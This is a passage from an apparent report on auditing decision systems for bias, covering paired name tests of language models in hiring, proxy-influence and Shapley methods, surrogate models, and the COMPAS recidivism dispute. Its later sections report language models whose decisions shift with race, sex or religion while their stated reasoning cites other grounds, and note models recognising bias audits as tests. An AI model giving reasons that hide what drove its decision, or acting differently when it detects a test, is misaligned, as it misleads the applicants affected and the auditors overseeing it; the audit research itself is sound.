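| Qwen3.5-397B | 543 | 792 | −1.04 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 |

Only GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of the 14 models, significantly favoured white-sounding names. Of the other 13, nine favoured Black-sounding names and four showed no significant gap. Seven of those nine results remained significant after correction for the number of models tested. Because pairs that share a job posting are not independent, Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis with each posting as the unit and reached the same conclusions.

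They describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but the older generation consists of a single model. In the Texas experiment, a model of the same name favoured minority candidates. The two audits used different tasks and may have used different versions of the model. GPT-oss-120b also accepted 13% of candidates in the race test but 45% in the sex test, although the instructions were the same and the candidates were built in much the same way. Something besides the names may have changed between the two tests.

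The sex test gave similar results. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, and most other models favoured women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes Rozado's test of 22 models across 70 professions, in which nearly all models preferred women.

Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They planned 36 comparisons in advance, and none was significant after correction. In hiring, the models rated Black-named applicants 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale. For yes-or-no decisions, the 95% interval for the gap ran from 0.5 points against them to 0.2 in their favour. When the models ranked several candidates at once, being listed first raised a candidate's rank by about a tenth of a place, which was at least as large as any effect of race in that test.

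Vohra and Ravikiran caught a mistake in their own work that shows why pairing matters. In a side test with reworded instructions, Black-named applicants appeared to lose 0.32 points, but the names in that subset had come with different applications. Comparing names on the same applications reduced the loss to 0.01.

On this evidence, recent models react only slightly to names on average, and more often in favour of women and minorities than against them. But each result holds only for the model and settings tested. In their audit of pain advice, Young and Matthews found no consistent racial difference across 24 combinations of model and settings. Across those combinations, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose for the same white male patient ranged from 6% to 93%.

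### What a name signals

A changed name may suggest age, religion or social class as well as race or sex, and the system could be reacting to any of these. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) states that "a name rarely points to one clean attribute". Individual names, such as Dustin in Sweeney's study of arrest advertisements, also have associations of their own.

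Using many names per group reduces the influence of any single one. Gaebler and colleagues used 20 names for each combination of race and sex, and found that accounting for the effects of individual names hardly changed their results. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, also swaps names within the same group, such as Keisha for Aaliyah. If these swaps change as many decisions as swaps between groups, the auditor has little reason to blame race.

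These steps do not separate race from class if most of the Black-sounding names also suggest a poorer background. Vohra and Ravikiran concede that their design cannot separate the two. An auditor could choose names that match in class, or add details that make the applicant's background clear in both versions. The distinction may not matter for some purposes, because an employer that rejects Black-sounding names as a sign of poverty is still turning away Black applicants. But an auditor who wants to identify the basis of the decision has to know which signal the system used.

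Auditors can also check a result by signalling race in a different way. Young and Matthews stated race outright in some runs and used only names in others. They also cite an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different signals of the same group led to different conclusions about the size and even the direction of bias. A result found using names may therefore not hold when the signal is dialect, a photograph or a ticked box.

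### Whether race can change alone

A paired test assumes that an experimenter can change a person's race while keeping everything else about them the same. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that race cannot be separated in this way, because social facts about how people live and how others treat them are part of what race is. If she is right, "the same applicant, but of another race" may not describe anyone, and somebody has to judge beforehand which differences belong to race and which count as qualifications.

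Gaebler and colleagues had to make such judgments about colleges, because some signal race. They replaced each applicant's real college with one of three large Texas universities, chosen at random, so that the college wouldn't contradict the name. But the test would not have detected a model that gave lower scores to graduates of historically Black colleges. Whether those lower scores would be racial discrimination or a judgment about education is the kind of question Kohler-Hausmann has in mind.

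Auditors can reply by claiming only that, whatever race is, they changed some text in a file and the decision changed with it. This claim is precise for software, since the file is all the system receives. The reply works well when an audit finds an effect, but it offers little reassurance when an audit finds none. The invented lender would pass any test that changed only names, even if it had chosen its postcodes to avoid a minority.

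In the Texas applications, removing names and pronouns barely changed the gaps between the real groups of applicants, and language models could still infer race and sex from what remained. *Beyond the Name* (2026) examines the same kind of leakage in résumés written for Australian jobs. So even if a test finds that names have no effect on a decision, race may still affect it through the rest of the file.

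### Invented files

Even a well-designed pair may not resemble any input the system receives in practice. Vohra and Ravikiran had only 12 basic profiles for each field. Young and Matthews drafted six of their cases with a language model and had no clinician review them, though they also used 50 cases that clinicians had written.

Unrealistic files can distort the measured size of an effect even when the test is sound. The invented lender's 15-point deduction for a listed postcode changes the decision only for people who would otherwise score at least 40 but less than 55. The measured effect is 20 percentage points if 20% of the auditor's files fall in that range, but 2 points if 2% do, although the rule is the same. An auditor should therefore use borderline files to find out whether a factor can ever matter, and start from a sample of real applications, as Gaebler and colleagues did, to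 find out how many people it affects.

The way the auditor presents the files can also affect the result. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that were identical except for the names, the models declared a tie every time. The models also declared ties when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties revealed nothing about race. When asked what such requests were for, the models usually described them as tests of fairness or bias. Query results may not match how a system behaves in practice if the system can recognise a test, although Cen and Alur regard the match as guaranteed.

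### One person's refusal

An average effect doesn't show why a particular applicant was refused. In the example with 1,000 pairs, the system refused 465 of the applications with Black-sounding names but accepted 65 of those same applications with a white-sounding name. If the system always gives the same file the same decision, the name made the difference in 14% of these refusals. The average also doesn't show that 35 applications did better with a Black-sounding name. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-oss-120b had almost no average gap, yet its decision changed in 11.7% of pairs. They didn't resubmit unchanged files, so some of those changes may have been random.

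To learn about one person, the auditor has to test that person's own file. Changing only the postcode on the refused woman's application turned her refusal into an approval, which shows that the postcode mattered in her case. Cen and Alur note that such tests can help people seeking a remedy. If the system can give different answers to the same file, the auditor should submit both versions many times, and can then say only how much the change raised her chances of approval. The auditor also has to think of testing the postcode, though programs can now generate and try many candidate changes automatically. The test requires her complete file and the version of the system that refused her, which the lender may since have replaced.

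## Measuring influence and reconstructing the rule

A test that changes only names would miss any influence that ethnicity has on the invented lender's decisions through its list of postcodes. To measure that influence, the auditor has to remove any information that reveals ethnicity from the other inputs.

### Influence through proxies

Adler, Falk and colleagues (2017), in *Auditing black-box models for indirect influence*, propose a way to measure an attribute's indirect influence on decisions. An input has direct influence if changing it alone changes decisions. An attribute has indirect influence if it affects decisions through any input that carries information about it. The auditor needs query access to the system, a set of realistic files, and each person's value for the attribute, even if the system never receives that value.

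A program first changes the files just enough that nobody could predict the attribute from them. For a numerical input such as income, it matches people by their rank within their own group. If the applicant at the 30th percentile of group A earns 30,000 and the one at the 30th percentile of group B earns 24,000, the program sets both incomes to 27,000. For a yes-or-no input, it equalizes the share of each group that has a yes. If 10 of 100 applicants in group A and 50 of 100 in group B live in listed postcodes, the program gives 20 people in group A a listed postcode and 20 in group B an unlisted one, so that each group has 30 people in listed postcodes.

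The auditor then submits the altered files to the unaltered system and calculates

indirect influence = accuracy on the original files − accuracy on the altered files

where accuracy is the share of decisions that match the known outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid.

A loss of accuracy is an awkward measure of what decisions depend on. If the alterations make ten right decisions wrong and ten wrong decisions right, accuracy stays the same although twenty decisions have changed. Adler and colleagues also offer a version based on consistency, the share of decisions that stay the same. They introduced it because accuracy ranked inputs erratically on a small German credit dataset. Consistency suits an auditor better, and it doesn't require data on outcomes. If 16 of the 40 people with altered postcodes get a different decision, and nothing else in the files differs between the groups,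 consistency is 184/200, or 92%. Ethnicity, which the software never receives, then has an indirect influence of 8 percentage points.

Adler and colleagues tested the method on invented data in which three columns carried the same information. Column A was the row number, B was twice A, and C was minus A. A decision tree learned to sort the rows into two classes using a single test on A. The table shows how many of its decisions stayed the same under an older method, which randomises one column, and under the new one.

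| Column | Decisions unchanged after randomising the column | Decisions unchanged after removing its information from all columns |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% |
| B | 100% | 53% |
| C | 100% | 53% |
| Random numbers | 100% | 96% |
| A constant | 100% | 100% |

Randomising correctly shows that A is the only column the tree uses. The new method correctly shows that B and C also carry information the tree's decisions depend on. However, it gives the random numbers an influence of 4 points, probably because they are slightly related to A by chance in a limited sample. An auditor should therefore add a column of random numbers to any real audit and distrust any influence no larger than that column's.

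The difference between the methods also appears in real data. Adler and colleagues trained a decision tree on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Randomising the sex or race column changed almost none of its decisions. Removing the information about sex from all columns changed 13% of them, and doing the same for race changed 8%.

The program alters one column at a time, so combinations of columns may still reveal the attribute, and Adler and colleagues do not claim that it removes all information about it. A high score also doesn't show that the system did anything wrong. If the groups differ in income, the method counts income's effect as an influence of ethnicity, even if income is a sound guide to repayment. To find out where the influence comes from, the auditor can alter only the postcodes, then only the incomes, and compare the results.

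### Sharing out the effect

An auditor can measure an input's influence by randomising it. For instance, the auditor replaces each applicant's postcode with one from another applicant's file and counts the decisions that change. Quantitative Input Influence, which Datta and colleagues proposed in 2016, is a family of such measures. The auditor chooses which inputs to randomise and how, and can use ideas from game theory to divide a joint effect among several inputs.

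Sharing is necessary because inputs often matter only in combination. Suppose the auditor compares the refused woman, who scored 25 points, with an approved man who has also lived at his address for six years. He earns 45,000, has no missed payments and lives outside the listed postcodes, so he scores 57. Giving him any one of her income, missed payment or postcode would still leave him with at least 40 points, enough for approval, but giving him all three would lower his score to 25 and he would be refused.

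The usual solution is the Shapley value. The auditor changes the approved applicant's file into the refused applicant's, one feature at a time, in every possible order, and notes which change turns the approval into a refusal.

| Order of changes | Points after each change | Step that causes the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Income, missed payment, postcode | 50, 40, 25 | Postcode |
| Missed payment, income, postcode | 47, 40, 25 | Postcode |
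| Income, postcode, missed payment | 50, 35, 25 | Postcode |
| Missed payment, postcode, income | 47, 32, 25 | Postcode |
| Postcode, income, missed payment | 42, 35, 25 | Income |
| Postcode, missed payment, income | 42, 32, 25 | Missed payment |

The postcode causes the refusal in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is two thirds. Income and the missed payment get one sixth each. Shapley values always add up to the whole difference between the two decisions.

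Shapley values also depend on the comparison file. If the approved man earned 60,000 instead of 45,000, he would start with 72 points and would be refused only if he were given both her income and her postcode. Those two inputs would each have a share of one half, and the missed payment would have none. In practice, auditors average over many comparison files. Ten inputs can be changed in more than 3.6 million orders, so programs try a random sample. A published Shapley value means little unless the auditor also reports which comparison files they used.

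The three scores therefore measure different things. An indirect influence of 8 points for ethnicity means 8% of decisions would change if the files no longer revealed it. A score of 8% from randomising postcodes means 8% of decisions would change if people had random postcodes. A Shapley value of two thirds for the postcode means it accounts for two thirds of the difference between two decisions or two averages.

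Neither randomising nor sharing detects influence that works through proxies, because an attribute missing from the file gets a score of zero. Adler and colleagues note that Datta's measures can help if the auditor first identifies the proxies and then looks up the influence of each. In one model of the census data, marital status had the most influence and family relationship the third most. Both were proxies for sex, which came ninth. An auditor who looked only at the score for sex would have missed the influence of these proxies, and adding up the proxies' scores doesn't give the total influence of sex.

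### Fitting a simpler rule

An auditor can fit a surrogate model to the whole system to learn how it combines its inputs, which influence scores do not show. LIME and SHAP, by contrast, describe the system's behaviour around one case.

Suppose the auditor submits 2,000 loan applications like those the lender normally receives and records the decisions. A program fits a small decision tree to 1,500 of them. The auditor then checks how often the tree's decisions match the lender's on the other 500. This check must use fresh cases because a large enough tree could memorise the first 1,500.

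If the tree agrees with the lender on 480 of the 500, the agreement is 96%, with a 95% interval of about 94% to 98%. How good this is depends on how often the lender refuses. If it refuses 90% of applicants, a surrogate that refuses everybody agrees with it 90% of the time. The errors may also be concentrated in one kind of case. The cruder rule from earlier, which refuses anyone in a listed postcode who earns less than 53,000, might match the points rule for nearly all ordinary applicants. But if 25 of the 500 live outside the listed postcodes and have several missed payments, and all 20 disagreements are among them, the surrogate is wrong for 80% of that group.

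A surrogate can match every decision it is tested on and still use a different rule. With no disagreements in 500 cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 0.6%. More importantly, two rules can use different inputs and give the same answers whenever those inputs vary together. Adler and colleagues, for example, also trained a support vector machine, a type of formula that can weigh many inputs at once, on their invented data. They then fitted a decision tree to its decisions as a surrogate. The tree had a single test, on column A, and matched every decision in the data used to fit it. But randomising A, B or C separately changed 12% or 13% of the machine's decisions, so the machine used all three.

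An auditor with query access can expose such a difference by submitting a file with a high A and a low B. The main difficulty in the long dispute over COMPAS was that the outsiders who studied it had only decision records.

### ProPublica's regression

COMPAS, made by Northpointe, gives defendants scores from 1 to 10 for the risk that they will commit another crime, and separately for the risk of a violent one. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the scores were biased against Black defendants. Its records, which Zhou and Joachims later used in their study of justifications, came from Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters obtained the scores through a public records request and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, they found that 3.75% of the matches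 were wrong.

ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 defendants to predict who would get a medium or high score for general risk. The controls were sex, the number of earlier crimes, the seriousness of the charge, whether the person reoffended within two years, and age in three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477, with a standard error of 0.069, so their odds of a medium or high score were about 1.6 times those of otherwise similar white defendants.

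ProPublica reported that Black defendants were "45 percent more likely" than white defendants to get a higher score. That figure applies to a man aged 25 to 45 who was charged with a felony, had no earlier crimes and did not reoffend. In the regression, his chance of a higher score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black. With five earlier crimes, the chances would be about 45% and 57%, a relative difference of 26%. The corresponding headline figure for violent risk was 77%.

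In its main article, ProPublica went further and told readers that the test had "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, reoffending, age and sex. This claim was too strong because the regression could control only for what the records contained, and COMPAS also uses a questionnaire about matters such as work and education. Controlling for later reoffending makes sense when asking whether the scores were justified, but the software could not have used that information to produce them.

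### Error rates and what they reveal

ProPublica also compared error rates by race, and this comparison got more attention than the regression. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score.

Northpointe disputed the analysis, and so did researchers with no stake in COMPAS. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp argue that a test should be judged for bias by whether the same score predicts the same outcome for both groups, and that a difference in average scores is not evidence of bias. By that standard COMPAS did fairly well. Police rearrested 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants with low scores, 53% and 56% of those with medium scores, and 73% and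 75% of those with high scores.

Both sets of figures can be correct. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend and 400 of 1,000 in another. A score flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. It therefore flags 500 people in the first group, 200 of them wrongly, and 400 in the second, 160 of them wrongly. Those errors affect 40% of the 500 non-reoffenders in the first group and 27% of the 600 in the second. When groups reoffend at different rates, a score that is equally reliable for both will usually make unequal errors of the kind ProPublica reported. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defends its choice of measure, noting that Northpointe described how often the predictions came true, while ProPublica compared error rates among people with the same outcome.

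This part of the dispute is about fairness and reveals little about the basis of the scores. A rule that uses only age also produces such gaps. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tested a rule that predicted a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. The share of non-reoffenders flagged was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and the share of reoffenders missed was about 10 points higher for white defendants. These gaps are roughly half the size of those for COMPAS. They arise because the Black defendants in the records were younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33.

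All these comparisons treat a new arrest or charge as a new crime, though the person may not have committed one. *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) warns that datasets like this one can contain many measurement errors and biases, and that researchers often use them without allowing for how the criminal justice system works.

### Surrogates for a system nobody could query

Adler and colleagues tried their own method on the same records. They could not run COMPAS, so they trained two surrogates, a decision tree and a support vector machine, to predict whether each score was low, medium or high. Each was right 63% of the time. Guessing "low" for everyone would have been right about 54% of the time in ProPublica's data, so neither surrogate matched COMPAS closely.

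Removing the information about race lowered the accuracy of the decision tree by 24 percentage points, but that of the support vector machine by only 6. The larger drop is hard to interpret because it left the tree at 39% accuracy, well below what always guessing "low" would achieve. Part of the drop may therefore be due to how the tree handled the altered files.

A third surrogate, a list of 69 if-then rules, matched 75% of the scores, and race appeared in 36 of the rules. Adler and colleagues then looked for versions of each rule that used less information about race but worked almost as well, and race remained in 18. But Northpointe's published description of the score includes no term for race. In the surrogates, race may have stood in for the questionnaire answers that ProPublica didn't have. Adler and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration and recommend using such results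 only to suggest further investigation.

Surrogates that fit about equally well can depend on race to very different degrees, so an auditor should not rely on just one. Rudin and colleagues mention a study in which Fisher, Rudin and Dominici considered all the models that approximate COMPAS well and found those that depend on race the most and the least. Reporting the resulting range is more honest than reporting a single estimate.

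### The lowest score at each age

Rudin and colleagues took a different approach, which did not require a surrogate for the whole score. They began with Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which printed a formula for violent risk. With V, E and N standing for subscales on violence, vocation and education, and noncompliance, it amounts to

violent score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × (age at first arrest) + w₃V + w₄E + w₅N

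Each w is a weight, and each subscale summarises a group of questionnaire items. The formula produces a raw score, which the software converts to a number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a local population.

The records lacked many of the items.

| Subscale | Items available | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | General score |
| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | Violent score |
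| History of violence | 8 of 9 | Violent score |
| Vocation/education | 0 of 12 | Both |
| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | General score |

The records contained 11 of the 26 items behind the violent score and 4 of the 26 behind the general score. An ordinary regression on such records is prone to omitted-variable bias. For example, its estimate of the effect of age might include part of the effect of employment. Rudin and colleagues make this objection to several earlier attempts to reconstruct COMPAS.

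They solved this by looking only at the lowest raw score at each age. In the printed formula, the subscales can only raise a score. The lowest possible score for a 30-year-old therefore belongs to someone with zero on every subscale and a first arrest at 30, and it depends on age alone. Unrecorded answers can raise other people's scores without changing this minimum. If the formula is right, the minimum should fall by the same amount with each year of age, forming a straight line on a graph.

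It turned out to be curved, and Rudin and colleagues described it with a linear spline, a series of straight segments joined end to end.

| Score | Age | Lowest raw score |
|---|---|---|
| General | Up to 33.27 | −0.056 × age − 0.181 |
| General | 33.27 to 49.82 | −0.033 × age − 0.961 |
| General | Over 49.82 | −0.021 × age − 1.534 |
| Violent | Up to 21.77 | −0.205 × age + 1.815 |
| Violent | 21.77 to 34.51 | −0.070 × age − 1.114 |
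| Violent | 34.51 to 47.91 | −0.040 × age − 2.151 |
| Violent | Over 47.91 | −0.026 × age − 2.865 |

The lowest violent score falls by 0.205 between the ages of 20 and 21, but by only 0.026 between 50 and 51, about an eighth as much.

The method assumes that the score is a sum of separate terms, that no term except the two for age is ever negative, and that at most ages the records include at least one person with the lowest possible score. Rudin and colleagues could check the last assumption fully for criminal involvement and partly for violence and noncompliance, but not at all for the other two subscales.

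There is good indirect evidence for the floor, however. At many ages, several people with no recorded criminal history had exactly the same lowest score, as many as seven for the violent score. This would be unlikely if unrecorded answers had raised their scores by different amounts. The curve could also arise because the records contain more young people, and a larger group is more likely to include an extreme score. Rudin and colleagues tested this by using no more than 150 people of each age, and the curve hardly changed. They did discard fewer than ten people for each type of score who fell below the curve, assuming their ages were wrong.

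There is therefore strong evidence that the score is not linear in age, but weaker evidence that the spline is the exact age term. For someone on the floor, age and age at first arrest are the same number, so the curve may combine the effects of both. Even then, the printed formula would not explain the curve, because two linear terms add up to a straight line.

### Race after age

The shape of the age term matters because ProPublica's regression groups defendants into three broad age bands. The regression treats a man of 26 and a man of 32 as the same age, but according to the spline, the younger man's general score starts about 0.34 higher. If the Black defendants within a band are younger than the white ones, the regression will attribute some of this difference to race.

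Rudin and colleagues repeated the regression on their slightly different version of the data and got a similar coefficient for Black defendants, 0.521. They did not dispute the association. To test whether the scores depend on race beyond age and criminal history, they subtracted the age spline from each raw score and used four kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. For the general score, including race reduced the typical error of a linear model from 0.573 to 0.562, and that of the most accurate model from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most after accounting for age and criminal history.

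These figures don't fully justify that conclusion, because a gap between groups can matter even when accounting for it improves prediction only slightly. If two groups of equal size differ by d on average, ignoring the difference adds d²/4 to the average squared error. For the linear model, the average squared error fell from about 0.328 to 0.316, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.22. According to the spline, four years of age makes as much difference for a defendant under 33. This calculation is rough, since the records include more than two racial groups and race may be related to the other inputs, but the comparison cannot rule out a gap of that size.

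The result shows that ProPublica's race coefficient could have arisen without the use of race, or of any proxy for it other than age and criminal history, but not that it did. A more direct test would replace the three age bands in ProPublica's regression with the fitted curve and measure how far the coefficient for race falls.

Rudin and colleagues misdescribed ProPublica's analysis too. The 2018 version of *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* said that ProPublica had assumed a linear effect of age, although ProPublica had used age bands. The published version corrected this. Both versions reach the same conclusion about the regression but describe its flaw differently.

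### The maker's reply

Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, had objected before to claims about the inputs to COMPAS. Its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances* disputed an article's claim that COMPAS predicted risk from 137 inputs. According to the company, most of the 137 are used to assess what help a person needs, and the risk assessment "has six inputs only". The statement does not list the six.

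Jackson and Mendoza, two Northpointe researchers, later replied to the reconstruction. They called the printed formula a "clearly informal description" and said a guide for practitioners was not the place to discuss how the model transforms its variables. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote this reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* and answer that the formula is an equation, which a practitioner or reporter could easily take literally.

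The company did not explain in its reply how COMPAS treats age. But if its software used the printed formula, it could have said so, and its appeal to omitted transformations makes sense only if there are some. The reply therefore supports the reconstruction's main finding, that the score is not calculated with the linear formula in the guide. It doesn't confirm the spline, which remains an estimate for one county.

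The company was largely right about the number of inputs. Rudin and colleagues had written in 2018 that COMPAS "is based on 137 variables" and changed this to "up to 137" in the published article. In their reply, they accept that the violent score uses no more than 26. That number roughly fits the company's count of six if each subscale counts as one input, although the printed formula has only five terms.

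Rudin and colleagues argued that the spline captured the whole effect of age, because adding age to their models hardly improved predictions of the remainder. Another objection from Jackson and Mendoza is that the models without age still had age at first arrest, a close proxy for it. Rudin and colleagues reply that they looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since the models could have used that input to recover a person's age.

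The company's reply also improved the reconstruction. In the original analysis, Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age spline and found that criminal history seemed to matter surprisingly little. Jackson and Mendoza pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. With arrests, the lowest scores rose somewhat more clearly with criminal history. The wrong records may therefore partly explain the earlier result, and Rudin and colleagues now think that cleaner data might reveal how the formula uses criminal history as well.

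One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery, had a COMPAS violence score of 1, the lowest possible. If a criminal record can only raise the score, this suggests that someone entered his data wrongly or left some out, but only a person who can rerun the calculation could confirm this. Defendants face the same problem. Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form, and he could not show that the mistake had affected his score because the formula was secret.

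The largest gap concerns the questionnaire. Answers about work, education and drug use make up 22 of the 26 items behind the general score, but no outsider has established how much they count. One question asks how hard it is for the person to find a job above the minimum wage. If the answers differ by race, COMPAS could depend on race through them even though race is not an input. Adler and colleagues' method could measure this, given the answers and a working copy of the software. Jackson and Mendoza say that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and scoring. If so, an agency could run the test itself or let an external auditor do it. Defendants do not have that access, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this in Loomis.

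## Finding factors that a language model does not mention

The researchers who studied COMPAS knew which questions were on its form, even when they lacked the answers. A language model that reads free text has no fixed list of inputs. Suppose the invented lender replaces its points rule with a language model and asks applicants to describe their circumstances in a letter. The model's decisions could then depend on a postcode, but also on a spelling mistake, a mention of church or the purpose of the loan. An auditor can use a paired test to check any one of these factors, but only after suspecting that it matters.

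An unstated factor is an attribute of the input that shifts a model's decisions although the stated reasons don't cite it. Auditors therefore can't find one by reading the model's written reasoning, which is otherwise an obvious place to look for possible factors. Hint experiments create unstated factors artificially, but such factors also arise in ordinary tasks.

### Hiring with realistic instructions

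In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models 111 real résumés for IT jobs, changed only the names and pronouns, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. With short instructions, the models recommended interviews for Black and white candidates at about the same rate. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every gap favoured Black candidates, and the models favoured women over men when tested for sex bias. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

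In the tests with gaps of 6 to 9 points, the models answered only yes or no, so there was no reasoning to inspect. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, but came back when the instructions told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or sex in this reasoning when they searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it.

In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. It reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, and its reasoning never cited race or gender. It accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams, citing 20 years of increasingly responsible IT work, but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, citing its outdated format and lack of modern technology experience. Some of the 63 reversals may have been random, but chance is unlikely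 to explain the whole gap.

Karvonen and Marks also tested whether race caused the gaps in four models whose internals they could access. They averaged each model's internal calculations over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and treated the difference as the model's representation of race. When they fixed that part of every calculation midway between the two averages, the gaps fell below 2.5 points. The intervention also worked when the only sign of race was membership of an alumni network, such as Howard's or Georgetown's, which suggests the models were reacting to race and not just to the college's reputation.

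*Aligned but Blind* (2025) suggests why a model might use race without mentioning it. Safety training can make models represent race less in ambiguous contexts, so their safeguards may not activate. Strengthening models' representation of race reduced their implicit bias in that study, whereas Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by removing information about race. But *Aligned but Blind* measured word associations, so its explanation may not apply to hiring decisions.

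### Having a model propose the suspects

Karvonen and Marks chose the factors to test, race and sex, by hand. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this choice with a program that only needs to query the model. They ran it on 1,336 résumés for a technical job at Meta, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications.

The program sorts the applications into ten groups by content and takes three from each, so that the sample covers different kinds of applicant. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 applications, without seeing any decisions, and proposes factors that might influence a biased person. For each factor, o3 writes one instruction for adding it to an application and another for removing it. A second model follows the instructions to produce pairs of applications.

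Rewriting an application can easily change more than the intended factor. A third model therefore rates up to 100 pairs of applications per factor from 1 to 5, and the program keeps the factor only if at least 75% of these pairs score 4 or 5. One test of school prestige failed because some of its pairs compared a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college, so any effect could have come from the level of the degree.

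The program then submits the unaltered applications to the model under audit and drops any factor cited in the reasoning of more than 30% of the responses. It submits the pairs for the remaining factors and applies McNemar's test. It also drops any factor cited in the reasoning for more than 30% of the discordant pairs, where the factor may have changed the decision. Merely repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as citing it.

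Few factors survive all this. The table follows the loan factors for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Reason for dropping factors | Dropped | Left |
|---|---|---|
| (Proposed by o3) | – | 256 |
| Duplicates another factor | 65 | 191 |
| Pairs changed something else too | 39 | 152 |
| Cited in reasoning on unaltered applications | 68 | 84 |
| Cited in discordant pairs | 59 | 25 |
| No significant effect | 22 | 3 |

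The last three were two versions of race or ethnicity, and religion.

### Correcting for many tests

If none of the 84 factors tested had any effect, testing each at the usual 0.05 threshold would produce about four false alarms. The program therefore uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 84 ≈ 0.0006

The chance of any false alarm among the 84 is then at most about 5%. This correction is stricter than the Benjamini–Hochberg correction that Bommasani and colleagues used for hiring software. With 100 discordant pairs, a split of 60 to 40 is enough for significance in a single test, but this correction requires 68 to 32.

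The correction makes weak effects harder to find. With the threshold at 0.0006, detecting the 3-point effect from the earlier example would take about 2,000 pairs instead of 870.

To save money, the program starts with 200 applications and adds more in stages, stopping early if the evidence is strong enough. Each extra look at the results is another opportunity for a false alarm, so the program uses the O'Brien–Fleming method, which demands more evidence at the early stages. The result must exceed

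z = 3.43 / √t

where t is the share of the applications used so far. The required z is 6.87 after a quarter of them, 4.86 after half and 3.43 at the end. The program also abandons a factor if a simulation gives it less than a 1% chance of ever reaching significance. Stopping early cut costs by about a third. The whole experiment cost about $5,000, or $97 for each effect it reported, which many external auditors could afford.

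### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models released in 2025 and reported 52 effects.

| Applicants favoured | Hiring | Loans | University admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 points | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 |
| Racial, ethnic or religious minorities | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 |
| Those writing fluent English | – | 3 models, 2.1–4.8 | – |
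| Those writing formally | – | 2 models, 3.3–4.4 | – |
| Spanish speakers | 1 model, 4.0 | – | – |

A factor marked with a dash may still have affected decisions. In one hiring test, English proficiency raised acceptance by 21.5 points, but the program dropped it because 79% of responses mentioned it in their reasoning.

The 52 effects represent far fewer separate discoveries, because the program often tested the same attribute in several ways. All but six concern sex, race, ethnicity or religion. The repetition does provide a useful check. In some tests the added factor was being a woman, and in others it was being a man, yet both kinds found an advantage for women. A general preference for whichever version had the factor added would have produced an advantage for men in the second kind.

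The less expected factors are harder to interpret. In one pair of applications for a vacation loan, Gemma 3 27B treated the loan's purpose as a red flag when the application was written casually but rated the overall risk very low when it was written formally. The formal version also mentioned the applicant's family, so the two versions differed in more than tone, even though the factor passed the quality check.

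Arcuschin and colleagues ran a follow-up test comparing Spanish with French, German and Mandarin to see whether the models simply valued a second language. Adding Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points in all four models, while French and German had little effect, so the models may have been reacting to ethnicity. But each test used only 200 pairs, and none of the results were statistically significant after the correction. The follow-up also left out QwQ-32B, which had shown the original effect.

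### Religion in loan decisions

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often if they belonged to a minority religion. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, the model's reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one case and as acceptable given the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. The model did not cite religion in its reasoning for either application.

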